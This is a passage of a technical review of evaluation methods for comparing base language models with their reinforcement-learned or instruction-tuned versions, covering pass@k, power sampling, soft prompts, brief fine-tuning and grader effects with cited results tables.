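A model can also reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model had solved in less than 5% of its attempts. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out an ambiguous case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Right answers reached through faulty reasoning therefore don't seem to have favoured the base model, though a dozen AIME problems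 are too few to be sure.

Their evidence is weaker for the further claim that every reasoning path of the trained model already exists in the base model. It rests partly on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the tokens of a text on average and equals 1 when every token is predicted with certainty. For two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the more predictable of its own solutions. But an average over tokens can hide one decisive step that the base model is very unlikely to take. If the base model gives 999 tokens of a solution a probability of 0.9 each and one crucial token a probability of one in a million, the perplexity is 1.13, compared with 1.11 if the crucial token were as likely as the others.

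Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability on long problems. A model that gets each of 40 steps right 70% of the time will complete all 40 about once in 1.6 million attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 98%, the model will complete all 40 about 45% of the time. Drawing enough samples to find the base model's successes would be impractical, so pass@k would show a new ability even though training had only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

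Finally, the trained models may fall behind at large k only because their attempts are more alike. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising a trained model's sampling temperature, which makes its choice of tokens more random, until its output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model then did slightly better at large k but still trailed the base model, so lost variety explains only part of the gap.

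### When reinforcement learning widens the range

Some later experiments found that training did widen the range of solvable problems. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a base model with a trillion parameters. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. The paper concludes that training first uncovers dormant abilities and then makes them reliable. Some of the early rise may come from the model learning the format, because the reward included a point for using the required tags.

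Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a model with a billion parameters and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. On GSM8K, this raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When they first fine-tuned a checkpoint on worked solutions, the fine-tuning raised pass@32 and the later reinforcement learning lowered it slightly. They suggest that the narrowing reported by others comes from the fine-tuning stage.

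They prompted the base checkpoints carefully, using eight demonstrations, the number that worked best in a separate test, and gave the trained models none. But their measurements stop at k = 32, and many of Yue's curves cross only at larger k. Yue's math models also narrowed without a separate fine-tuning stage, so fine-tuning can't fully explain the narrowing unless question-and-answer pairs in pretraining had a similar effect.

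What the model learned in pretraining also matters. Reinforcement learning helped Bansal's small model less on harder problems from MATH. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gain far more than making the model four times larger. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that reinforcement learning mostly improves skills the base model already has but may produce new ones near the edge of its competence. Some researchers it covers argue that producing new skills requires unfamiliar tasks and long training.

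In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove a version of this limit for simplified models in which each prompt has exactly one correct response. If the base model produces that response with probability α, the number of attempts needed for training grows roughly as 1/α, because a model rewarded only for its final answer learns nothing until an attempt succeeds. A model that guesses each of N tokens from V possibilities has α = V^(−N), so with 10 possible tokens and 20 positions, training could need on the order of 10²⁰ attempts. If each token is instead scored as the model writes it, the worst case grows only as N × V, ignoring some other factors, which is 200 in this example. Real networks may avoid the worst case by applying methods from problems they can solve to ones they can't.

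Hints are another way around the limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) finds problems just beyond the model's range, adds a little guidance from a teacher until some attempts succeed, and trains the model on them. The trained model could solve a wider range of problems at large k, but the teacher supplied information that the base model may have lacked. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions stayed ahead of its base model as k increased.

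### Choosing an answer without a key

A user without an answer key can't benefit from pass@k directly. In the example of 4 correct samples out of 256, the user has 252 wrong answers as well and may not be able to tell them apart. A majority vote picks the wrong answer if any single mistake appears five times. For a program with good tests, on the other hand, the user can simply run them. Yue and colleagues use pass@k to find the limits of a model, not to measure how useful it is, and the same caution applies to the pass@20 scores in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*

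Chain-of-thought decoding, which Xuezhi Wang and Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind proposed in 2024, selects an answer using only the model's own probabilities. A base model that always takes the most probable token often answers a bare question immediately, but a less probable first token may lead it to write out its working. The method has four steps:

1. Take the ten most probable first tokens instead of only the top one.
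2. Continue from each of them, always taking the most probable next token.
3. Find the final answer in each continuation. For each token of the answer, subtract the probability of the runner-up from that of the top choice, and average these margins.
4. Choose the answer with the largest margin, or add up the margins of continuations that agree and choose the answer with the largest total.

Suppose the most probable first token for the seashell problem is "8", with a probability of 0.40 against 0.30 for the runner-up, a margin of 0.10. Another continuation starts with "Kyle", calculates 24 and 48, and then gives 16 with a probability of 0.97 against 0.01 for the runner-up, a margin of 0.96. The method chooses 16 because its margin is larger.

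The prompt contains no demonstrations that could teach the model the task. But the method requires ten generations per question and a rule for finding the answer, and it fails when the model is confidently wrong.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use the probability of the whole response instead. They raise the probability of each complete response x to a power α and rescale:

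p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α,

where the sum covers all possible responses. With α = 4, the value they use, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Lowering the sampling temperature to 1/4 applies the same power to one token at a time, which can have the opposite effect. Suppose a model can give four responses. The correct one begins with token A and has a probability of 0.4, while three wrong ones begin with token B and have a probability of 0.2 each. With ordinary sampling, the model is right 40% of the time. At the lower temperature, it picks A or B first with probabilities proportional to 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so it is right only 16% of the time. Under the sharpened distribution, the correct response has a weight of 0.4⁴ and the wrong ones have a total weight of 3 × 0.2⁴, so the model is right 84% of the time.

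No one can add up the probabilities of all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two probabilities:

1. Generate a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Replace the old text x with the new text x′ with probability min(1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)]), where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x.
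4. Repeat the rewriting ten times, then add another block, until the response ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The algorithm never checks an answer. Karan and Du compared it with GRPO training on problems from MATH. Here are their results, in percent, for the two base models they tested.

| Model and method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
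| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sharpened sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Sharpened sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

(The two models have identical ordinary-sampling scores on HumanEval and on GPQA, which may be a copying error.)

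On MATH-500, GRPO raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 28.9 points. Sharpened sampling achieved 87% of that gain without training, and a lower temperature alone achieved 67%. On HumanEval, sharpened sampling with this model solved about 6 more of the 164 problems than GRPO did, but GRPO had trained only on mathematics. The paper's most dramatic result, a 59.8-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval, involves Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which is already instruction-tuned. GRPO lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so the comparison mainly shows that the training run went badly.

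### Later tests of sharpened sampling

Later work confirms most of the gain but not Karan and Du's explanation for it. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) says Karan and Du reported the best accuracy from a single random seed, which tends to overstate a method's accuracy. It reran their sampler with eight seeds and compared it with a faster variant guided by the model's uncertainty. The variant did significantly better on MATH-500 and about equally well on HumanEval and GPQA. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) aims to sample from the same distribution without repeatedly rewriting the output, and reports cutting latency more than tenfold.

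In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue that these samplers never reach the sharpened distribution with a practical amount of compute. In their tests, Karan and Du's algorithm behaved much like a simple search that keeps whichever text is more probable. They then compared simpler methods with Power-SMC, a later sampler that builds many partial responses in parallel. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B.

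| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 28.6 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 31.4 |
| Most probable of several responses, per token | 67.2 | 32.2 |
| Repeatedly keeping the 4 most probable of 16 partial responses | 70.0 | 29.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 |

Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the sharpened distribution more closely. With the Qwen2.5-7B base model, this produced uselessly short answers, because a short text has fewer tokens and so usually a higher total probability. The samplers avoid this problem because they match that distribution less closely. For a baseline, this mismatch hardly matters as long as the sampler gets good answers without an answer key.

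On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.5% in Yue's tests, 39.0% in Talwar's and 49.8% in Karan and Du's, and about 63% in the last two at a low temperature. Its GRPO-trained versions scored about 74% in both Yue's and Karan and Du's tests. Training therefore added 40 points in Yue's comparison and 24 in Karan and Du's, or 11 if the latter's low-temperature score is the baseline. The prompts and other settings differ between the papers, but the drop from 24 to 11 comes from changing how the base model was sampled in Karan and Du's tests.

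*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains a model to produce the sharpened answers in a single generation. The method used no reference answers and scored 3.8 points higher than GRPO on MATH-500, with the same starting checkpoint and training budget. The trained model can't serve as an untrained baseline, but its score supports the view that much of GRPO's advantage comes from sharpening.

### Many attempts without demonstrations

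Yandex uses pass@k for another reason, to make up for formatting errors. In its hardest tests, which leave out demonstrations, it allows up to 32 attempts, sampled at a temperature of 1.0 with a presence penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. On AIME 2026, Yandex's model and Qwen3.5 both solved 96.7% of the problems within 32 attempts, far more than the 3% expected from guessing. The choice of k still affects the comparison. On LiveCodeBench, Yandex's model led Qwen3.5 by 8.5 points with one attempt but only 0.8 with eight.

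DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base most likely scored near zero in these tests because a bare question doesn't lead it to start a long solution. Similarly, the earlier DeepSeek-V3-Base often didn't try to answer without a template. The difficulty of the problems may also have contributed, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did far better on LiveCodeBench with one worked demonstration.

Extra attempts can't make up for such an unsuitable prompt. If a model gives a usable solution once in 1,000 attempts, pass@32 is about 3%, and reaching 80% would take about 1,600 attempts. Adding one demonstration to the prompt is a far more efficient way to find out what the model can do.

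### What equal inference cost requires

A comparison at equal inference compute has to count every token a method generates, including discarded drafts. Karan and Du estimate that their sampler generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for an average MATH-500 response of 679 tokens. Their formula is an approximation that works best for long responses. Adding up the four blocks in a response of this length gives about 13 times as many.

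The GRPO version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 671 tokens per response, so with the same compute it could generate roughly 9 to 13 responses and take a majority vote. Karan and Du allow it only one. The low-temperature scores are a fairer comparison because both models generate a single response. In that comparison, GRPO leads by 9.5 points on MATH-500, 2.5 on HumanEval and 4.6 on GPQA.

When a base model is compared with a reasoning-tuned model, the base model often gets less computing time. In its longest reasoning mode, the final *Ring-Zero* model averages 20,817 tokens per response. A base model that writes 600 tokens per attempt could make about 35 attempts with that many tokens. It should then have to choose one answer by vote or by probability, because pass@35 would use the answer key to find a correct attempt. Token counts are a fair measure of computation only when the models are similar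 in size.

Training also takes compute, but only once. Karan and Du estimate that running their sampler on a set of questions takes about as much generation as one GRPO pass over the same number of questions with eight attempts each. The sampler needs that much generation again for every new set of questions, whereas the trained model answers them with the ordinary amount.

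## Studies that give the base model a small amount of training

A tester can try many prompts and sampling methods, and a better one may still exist. Some researchers therefore train the base model briefly on the kind of test it is about to take instead of searching for the right wording. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that comparing base models at face value makes little sense. However, the brief training may also teach the base model some of what the comparison is meant to credit to post-training.

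### Ten trained vectors

A language model converts each token of its input into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. A soft prompt is a few extra vectors that don't correspond to any words. The tester runs training examples through the model and adjusts only the numbers in the extra vectors to make the right answers more probable. Google's *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* describes the original method, in which five vectors, or about 20,000 numbers, were enough to steer a model with 11 billion parameters.

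Erkan and colleagues use a soft prompt of ten vectors, equal in size to about 0.0006% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model. They train it on the benchmark's training split for 80 steps and then apply it to the test split. In Erkan's tests, the training takes about a minute and a half and uses about 640 examples. With the soft prompt, the model answers the seashell problem by writing out the three calculations in GSM8K's notation, ends with "#### 16" and stops.

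To check whether the training teaches the model anything, the researchers track two scores. Format-following accuracy measures whether the answer has the required form, even if it is wrong. Knowledge accuracy measures whether the answer is correct, whatever its form. To compute it, they rank the options by log-likelihood on multiple-choice tests, and on open-ended tests they have a second model, Qwen3-32B, look for the correct answer anywhere in the output. During training, format-following accuracy rose to between 90 and 100%, by about step 40 on multiple-choice tests and step 80 on open-ended ones, while knowledge accuracy stayed flat.

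Erkan and colleagues tested seven models on seven datasets. Soft prompts brought the base models closer to their post-trained versions than zero-shot or three-shot prompts did, and Erkan reports that only soft prompts closed the gap. Soft prompts also better predicted the ranking of the post-trained models, measured by the number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other. With ordinary prompts, many base models scored near zero, and the sorting program put tied models in alphabetical order. One ranking based on near-zero scores was about 11 swaps from the post-trained ranking. If it included all seven models, it was no better than a random order, which averages 10.5 swaps.

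The near-zero scores with three demonstrations are surprising, though, because four small base models in *PostTrainBench* averaged 45% on GSM8K with a few-shot prompt. One possible reason is the exact-match marking, which fails an output that gives the right answer in the right form and then starts another question. A stop string would prevent this without any training. The soft prompt also had about 640 labelled examples to learn from, while the few-shot prompt had three. By Perez and colleagues' standard, a tester with 640 examples should also use them to choose the demonstrations. The results show that soft prompts beat a basic three-shot prompt, but a carefully run few-shot test might come much closer.

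### Following instructions without learning to

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied how little training it takes to turn a base model into something like a chat model. They fine-tuned two base models on 1,030 good answers with the requests removed, so the training couldn't teach which answer belongs to which request. They also fine-tuned the base models on single narrow tasks, such as writing a poem for a given title. A judge model then compared each version's answers with those of the same base model after normal instruction tuning. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each version won, where 50 would mean equal quality.

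| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Trained on answers without requests | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Trained on school arithmetic | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Trained on poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Trained on short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Trained on recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Trained on chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

When asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on arithmetic word problems explained the names in ordinary prose, which it can't have learned from those problems. Its answers to general questions still ended with four hash signs and a number, as in the training data. Only the chess models failed, because they answered almost every request with a chess game.

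Hewitt and colleagues then left Llama-2's weights alone and adjusted its next-token probabilities with three hand-written rules. Hewitt's web page on *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* gives the main settings:

1. Raise the score of the end-of-text token steadily, from 0 at the start of the answer to 15 at token 250.
2. Change the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For example, the opening angle bracket, with which the chat markers begin, loses 4.
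3. Subtract 1.5 from the score of every token already used in the answer.

A score of r multiplies a token's odds by e^r. At token 250, the first rule makes stopping about 3.3 million times more likely relative to any unadjusted token. The third rule makes a repeated token about 4.5 times less likely. With all three rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons, about as often as the best Llama-2 model trained on a single task. Removing any one rule lowered its win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

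These rules work because the base model can already roughly match answers to requests. Before instruction tuning, Llama-2 gave a request's own answer a higher probability than another request's answer 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% afterward. But it gave other text, such as a repeat of the prompt's markers, a higher probability than either answer. Llama-2's developers may have included instruction data in its pretraining, which would make these results less remarkable, but OLMo's results are similar and its developers did not deliberately include any.

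A base model therefore does poorly in a chat test largely because it fails to stop, repeats itself and writes out the markers. Still, a model that wins 24% of comparisons performs well below an instruction-tuned one, and a judge's preference between two answers does not measure difficult reasoning.

### Twenty-nine worked solutions

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on as few as 29 solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning-tuned model, recovered substantial reasoning performance. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters apparently learned to write like R1, since they became better at predicting similar solutions they had not seen, but their reasoning performance improved little or got worse.

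The study also trained the large model with a rank-1 LoRA. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a small correction to each of the model's weight matrices and trains only the corrections. Rank 1 is normally the smallest size. Training with the rank-1 LoRA updated 0.03% as many parameters as full fine-tuning and still improved performance substantially.

The study suggests that reasoning is already partly latent in larger models. This is plausible, since 29 solutions can't cover much mathematics. But the same pattern would appear if larger models learn faster from a few examples, as Pan and colleagues found with demonstrations in the prompt. All the models in the study were versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, so they had already had instruction tuning. The result therefore applies to turning an instruction-tuned model into a reasoning-tuned one, and doesn't show how 29 solutions would affect a base model.

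### The same training for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models and found that those trained after November 2023 scored higher than older ones that had used the same amount of pretraining compute, by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The newer models might have learned more from each unit of compute, or their developers might have trained them on more text that resembled the tests. To find out which, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The difference between old and new models fell to half a point on both tests.

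They then checked the method on a score gap they had created. Fine-tuning some of the older models on this data put those models 8.6 points ahead of untreated copies on MMLU and 22.3 points ahead on GSM8K. Further fine-tuning of both groups reduced each lead to 0.6 points.

Changing the format of the multiple-choice tests provides a second check. The table shows the difference in points between newer and older models.

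| Test | Full text of the answers | Answer letters | Answer letters, after shared training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Without any extra training, the newer models had hardly any advantage when the tester compared the full text of the answers. Their lead on these tests must therefore come mostly from being better at answering with a letter. The shared training data for ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag was the set made for MMLU, so the data only had to resemble the task, not the particular test.

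No such check exists for GSM8K. The older models may have caught up because they learned to do the mathematics from the 600,000 worked examples, in which case the newer models' original 19-point lead was a real difference in ability.

Models with more pretraining compute still scored higher after the shared training, so the method does not remove every difference. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found that it also makes model rankings more consistent across benchmarks, and they recommend it as a default part of testing.

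The tester still has to choose the data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Their alternative needs only one labelled example. They first apply reinforcement learning to that example, which teaches the model the format. The model then answers each test question many times, without access to the correct answers, and is rewarded whenever its answer matches its most common one. Scores varied by less than a point depending on which labelled example they used.

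Wang and Heckel gave a small amount of training to the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to reasoning models that other teams had trained from it. In published results, the reasoning models led by 27.07 points on average. After the extra training, that lead almost disappeared, and the base model did better than several of them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, stayed ahead. In a separate test, models given the extra training on one half of MATH-500 scored almost as well on the other half, so they had not simply adapted to particular questions.

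The original 27 points are uncertain because the base model's score came from Liu and colleagues, whose four prompts produced scores from 0 to 69% on MATH-500. The more serious problem is that the treatment is itself reinforcement learning with GRPO, the same algorithm used in many of the training runs it is used to evaluate. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. Their experiment shows that a short run with almost no correct answers can reproduce most of those gains, which suggests that the ability came largely from pretraining. But it doesn't show that the base model could perform as well before any reinforcement learning. A majority vote among the untrained base model's answers would be a useful control, because it also relies on agreement among answers but doesn't change any weights.

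### Predicting the result of post-training

A developer choosing among several base models mainly wants to know which will be best after post-training. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, found that base models' scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU poorly predicted their post-trained performance on HealthBench, a test of health advice. Their method, RuDE, requires neither training nor long answers from the base model.

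Li's team built 28,683 pairs of answers covering medicine, law and finance, complex instructions and creative writing. For each request, Gemini 3 Pro wrote one answer that meets every item on a checklist and another of similar length that breaks one to five items, and GPT-4.1 checked both. The base model sees two solved examples, then a new pair marked A and B, and has to pick the better answer. Human reviewers agreed with the labels on 92% of a sample of 100.

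Across base models with 4 billion to a trillion parameters, accuracy at picking the better answer correlated strongly with the scores of the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. For complex instructions, the correlation was 0.91. The method also correctly predicted that Qwen3-4B-Base would outperform the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Base after Li and colleagues trained both with reinforcement learning. That is only one pair, and the prediction was not especially difficult because the smaller model belongs to a newer generation.

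Predicting a ranking is easier than setting a baseline, because a method can put base models in the right order and still give a wrong estimate of how much post-training added to each. If three base models score 10, 20 and 30% and their post-trained versions score 60, 70 and 80%, the correlation is perfect and every gap is 50 points. If better prompting raised all three base scores by 30 points, the correlation would still be perfect, but the gaps would shrink to 20 points. This limitation also applies to Erkan's rankings.

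### Has the training taught the model something?

Researchers who use brief training usually argue that it's too small to teach anything. The amount of data varies enormously between the studies.

| Study | Training data |
|---|---|
| Wang and Heckel | 1 labelled example, plus the test questions without answers |
| *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* | 29 long solutions |
| Erkan | About 640 examples per benchmark |
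| Hewitt and colleagues | 1,030 answers without requests |
| Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | About 100,000 or 600,000 examples |

A small dataset can't teach much factual knowledge, but a single example can be enough to convey a rule or a method, and one with a long solution shows many steps. A large dataset doesn't always teach more than a small one, because the model may learn all it needs from the first few hundred examples. Testing the model repeatedly as the dataset grows is more informative than looking at the dataset's size. If the score jumps and then levels off, the training probably elicited an ability the model already had. If the score keeps rising, as it did when Shrivastava and colleagues went from about 2,000 correct labels to 30,000, the model is probably learning something new.

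The number of trained parameters limits how much information the training can store. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 91% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning that changed only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. The phrase "Let's think step by step" takes 24 bytes as plain text. School arithmetic can't fit into 26 bytes, so the model must already have been able to do it. The argument is much weaker for Erkan's ten vectors, whose roughly 42,000 numbers take up about 84 kilobytes at the same precision, enough for some 14,000 words of text. Eighty training steps are unlikely to fill that space with anything useful, but that limit comes from the short training, not the number of parameters.

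Training even one parameter can raise a score without revealing any ability. If 70% of the claims in a test are true, a model that was guessing at random can go from 50% to 70% by learning to always answer "True". But training only a few parameters may also fail to bring out an ability the model has. Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti found in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* that rank-8 LoRA corrections consistently failed to bring out reasoning in models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The models may have had little reasoning ability, or the corrections may have been too small to bring it out.

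Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, turns the parameter count into a measurement. The distance between a model M and a behaviour is the smallest number of soft-prompt vectors that brings the model's error below a chosen threshold:

C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T },

where D is the training data, T the threshold and L the error with n vectors. Pythia 410M, a small base model, had an error of 19.8 when it was supposed to repeat a single token indefinitely. One vector reduced this to 0.158 and four to 0.0003, so the behaviour was very close. Predicting ordinary text, which pretraining had already optimised directly, did not improve even with 64 vectors.

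Nordby prefers soft prompts to LoRA because LoRA changes the model's internal workings and may add abilities that no input could have produced. A soft prompt can only use what the frozen network already does with its input. This is an advantage, but a soft prompt could still teach the model something new, because a frozen network can learn new mappings from its input, as it does from demonstrations. The measured distance also depends on how well the training finds good vectors, and larger models tend to need fewer vectors.

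Erkan's flat knowledge scores are more direct evidence, though they can also hide a change. On multiple-choice tests, the scores come from ranking the options by log-likelihood. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) criticises this method because the right option only has to stay marginally more likely than the others. A model's score can therefore stay the same while the text it generates changes a great deal. If training taught the model to work through a problem before choosing a letter, the score would probably not reflect the improvement.

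On open-ended tests, accepting a right answer anywhere in the output can also hide a change. Suppose the judge passes 60% of the base model's outputs before training, but 8 of those 60 percentage points come from outputs that give several answers. If the judge still passes 60% after training, when every output gives a single answer, the share of outputs that give only the right answer has risen from 52% to 60%. Even so, a large gain in mathematical ability would have raised the score, so Erkan's results make it unlikely that training taught the model much of the mathematics these tests measure.

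Transfer to a very different task is perhaps the most convincing sign that training triggered something the model could already do. For example, arithmetic training made models answer questions about geography. Transfer to a similar task is less informative, because a model that started writing out its steps after training on GSM8K would do better on other mathematics tests whether the training had taught it that habit or only triggered it. A lack of transfer doesn't prove that the training taught the model something new. The chess models could presumably still have answered questions, but their training had made chess moves far more probable than any other output.

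Removing information from the training data avoids much of this guesswork. For example, Hewitt's training on answers without requests closed 86% of the gap between Llama-2's original win rate and 50%. A tester could do the same with a soft prompt by training one set of vectors on GSM8K's questions and solutions, and another on the same solutions paired with the wrong questions. The second set would still learn the notation, the length and the hash signs, but not how a solution follows from its question. If both sets raised the score equally, the tester would have good reason to call the gain elicitation.

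### Training both models

The post-trained model should get the same brief training, because it can have trouble with a test's format too. Erkan and colleagues found that soft prompts can also help post-trained models. Suppose a soft prompt raises a base model's score from 20% to 55% and the post-trained model's from 60% to 68%. The gap is 40 points if neither model gets a soft prompt, 5 if only the base model does, and 13 if both do. As with ordinary prompts, tuning only the base model makes the gap look too small.

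Training both models on the same data can still disadvantage one of them. Short GSM8K solutions may teach a reasoning-tuned model to stop thinking too early, just as short demonstrations can. The tester should check on separate questions whether the training helps each model, and leave it out for any model it harms. Removing a soft prompt's vectors restores the original model exactly. Fine-tuning, which Yandex applied in the same way to both of its checkpoints, changes the weights, so the tester has to keep a copy of the old ones.

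Training both models on the same examples doesn't settle whether the base model learned something from them. The post-trained model has often been trained on thousands of similar problems already and has little to learn from another 640, while the base model may learn from all of them. The 13-point gap in the example is therefore what post-training added beyond what 640 examples can provide. That is the relevant number for a developer who would fine-tune either model anyway. If a researcher wants to know what the base model could do before any further training, the gap is probably too small, and the best-prompt gap is useful to report too.

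## Side-by-side tests of base and instruction-tuned models

Most published comparisons test both models without training either, using a prompt chosen for each. Recent tests of this kind have produced conflicting results about which model performs better, and much of the conflict comes from how the researchers prompted, sampled from and scored each model.

### Twenty attempts at each problem

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues compared eight base models, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, with their instruction-tuned versions. They used GSM8K, MATH-500, the medical calculations of MedCalc, and Math-Perturb Hard, a set of 279 competition problems altered so that memorised solutions no longer work. They report pass@20, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 20 attempts. These are the results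 on GSM8K, in percent.

| Model | Tuned, zero-shot | Tuned, 8-shot | Base model's lead, zero-shot | Base model's lead, 8-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 84.8 | 85.8 | 1.7 | −2.6 |
| SmolLM-3B | 72.0 | 90.1 | 14.5 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3B | 61.9 | 81.3 | −5.2 | −7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9 | 96.1 | 29.7 | −3.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.0 | 97.4 | 30.7 | −1.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 58.2 | 91.5 | 32.7 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.9 | 95.8 | 26.7 | 1.3 |
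| Kimi-K2 | 67.6 | 95.8 | 31.2 | 2.1 |

Without demonstrations, the base models lead by an average of about 20 points, but with eight demonstrations, the tuned models lead by half a point. For Llama3-70B, removing the demonstrations widens the base model's lead from about 4 points to 33, mainly because the tuned model loses 33 points while the base model loses less than 5.

Munjal and colleagues take this as a sign that tuned models rely on particular prompting patterns rather than their own reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the tuned models solved many of the problems but got no credit. The tuned Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters, scores 17 points below the tuned Qwen3-0.6B on school arithmetic, yet it solves 94% of MATH-500, which is much harder.

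The prompt may have lowered the tuned models' scores. It requires them to reply only in JSON, with one field for the reasoning and another for the answer. It also includes the instruction to "generate the required score", which fits a medical calculator better than a word problem about seashells. If a model puts "16 seashells" in the answer field, a strict marking program may reject it, whereas eight demonstrations would have shown the model that the answer should be a bare number. Reading a few dozen of the failed outputs would show whether this happened.

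The base models did not have to follow any format. A second model, Qwen3-0.6B, extracted the first final answer from each output, wherever it appeared. Qwen3-0.6B was not given the question, so it could not solve the problem itself.

The base and tuned models also generated their 20 attempts differently. The base models used chain-of-thought decoding, which starts every attempt with a different first token. The tuned models used ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.05, which raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the 20th power. If one token has a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, the less likely one is sampled about once in 3,300 times. The tuned models' 20 samples are therefore nearly identical, except where two tokens are almost equally probable.

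The difference in sampling matters a great deal for pass@20. If a model solves a problem in 30% of varied attempts, 20 independent attempts will almost certainly include a success, but 20 copies of one attempt will succeed only 30% of the time. The comparison is closer to pass@20 for the base models against pass@1 for the tuned ones. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not sample both sides the same way, and leave matched sampling for future work.

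If each model gets whichever of the two prompts it did better with, the base model leads in seven of the eight pairs, but by at most 3.9 points. More varied sampling for the tuned models could easily remove leads of that size.

### A 10.8-point gap that depends on the grader

Munjal and colleagues marked the MATH-500 answers with two programs, a standard grader and Math-Verify. These are the base models' leads in points.

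| Model | Standard grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −3.0 | −5.2 |
| SmolLM-3B | −14.2 | −11.6 |
| Llama-3B | −38.2 | −30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama3-70B | −7.2 | −3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −5.4 | −3.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

Regrading the same answers with Math-Verify cuts the Qwen3-14B base model's lead over the tuned model from 10.8 percentage points to 0.8, or four problems out of 500. The tuned model's score rises from 78.0% to 84.4%, and the base model's falls from 88.8% to 85.2%. For Kimi-K2, regrading changes which model leads, but the lead is only two problems both before and after.

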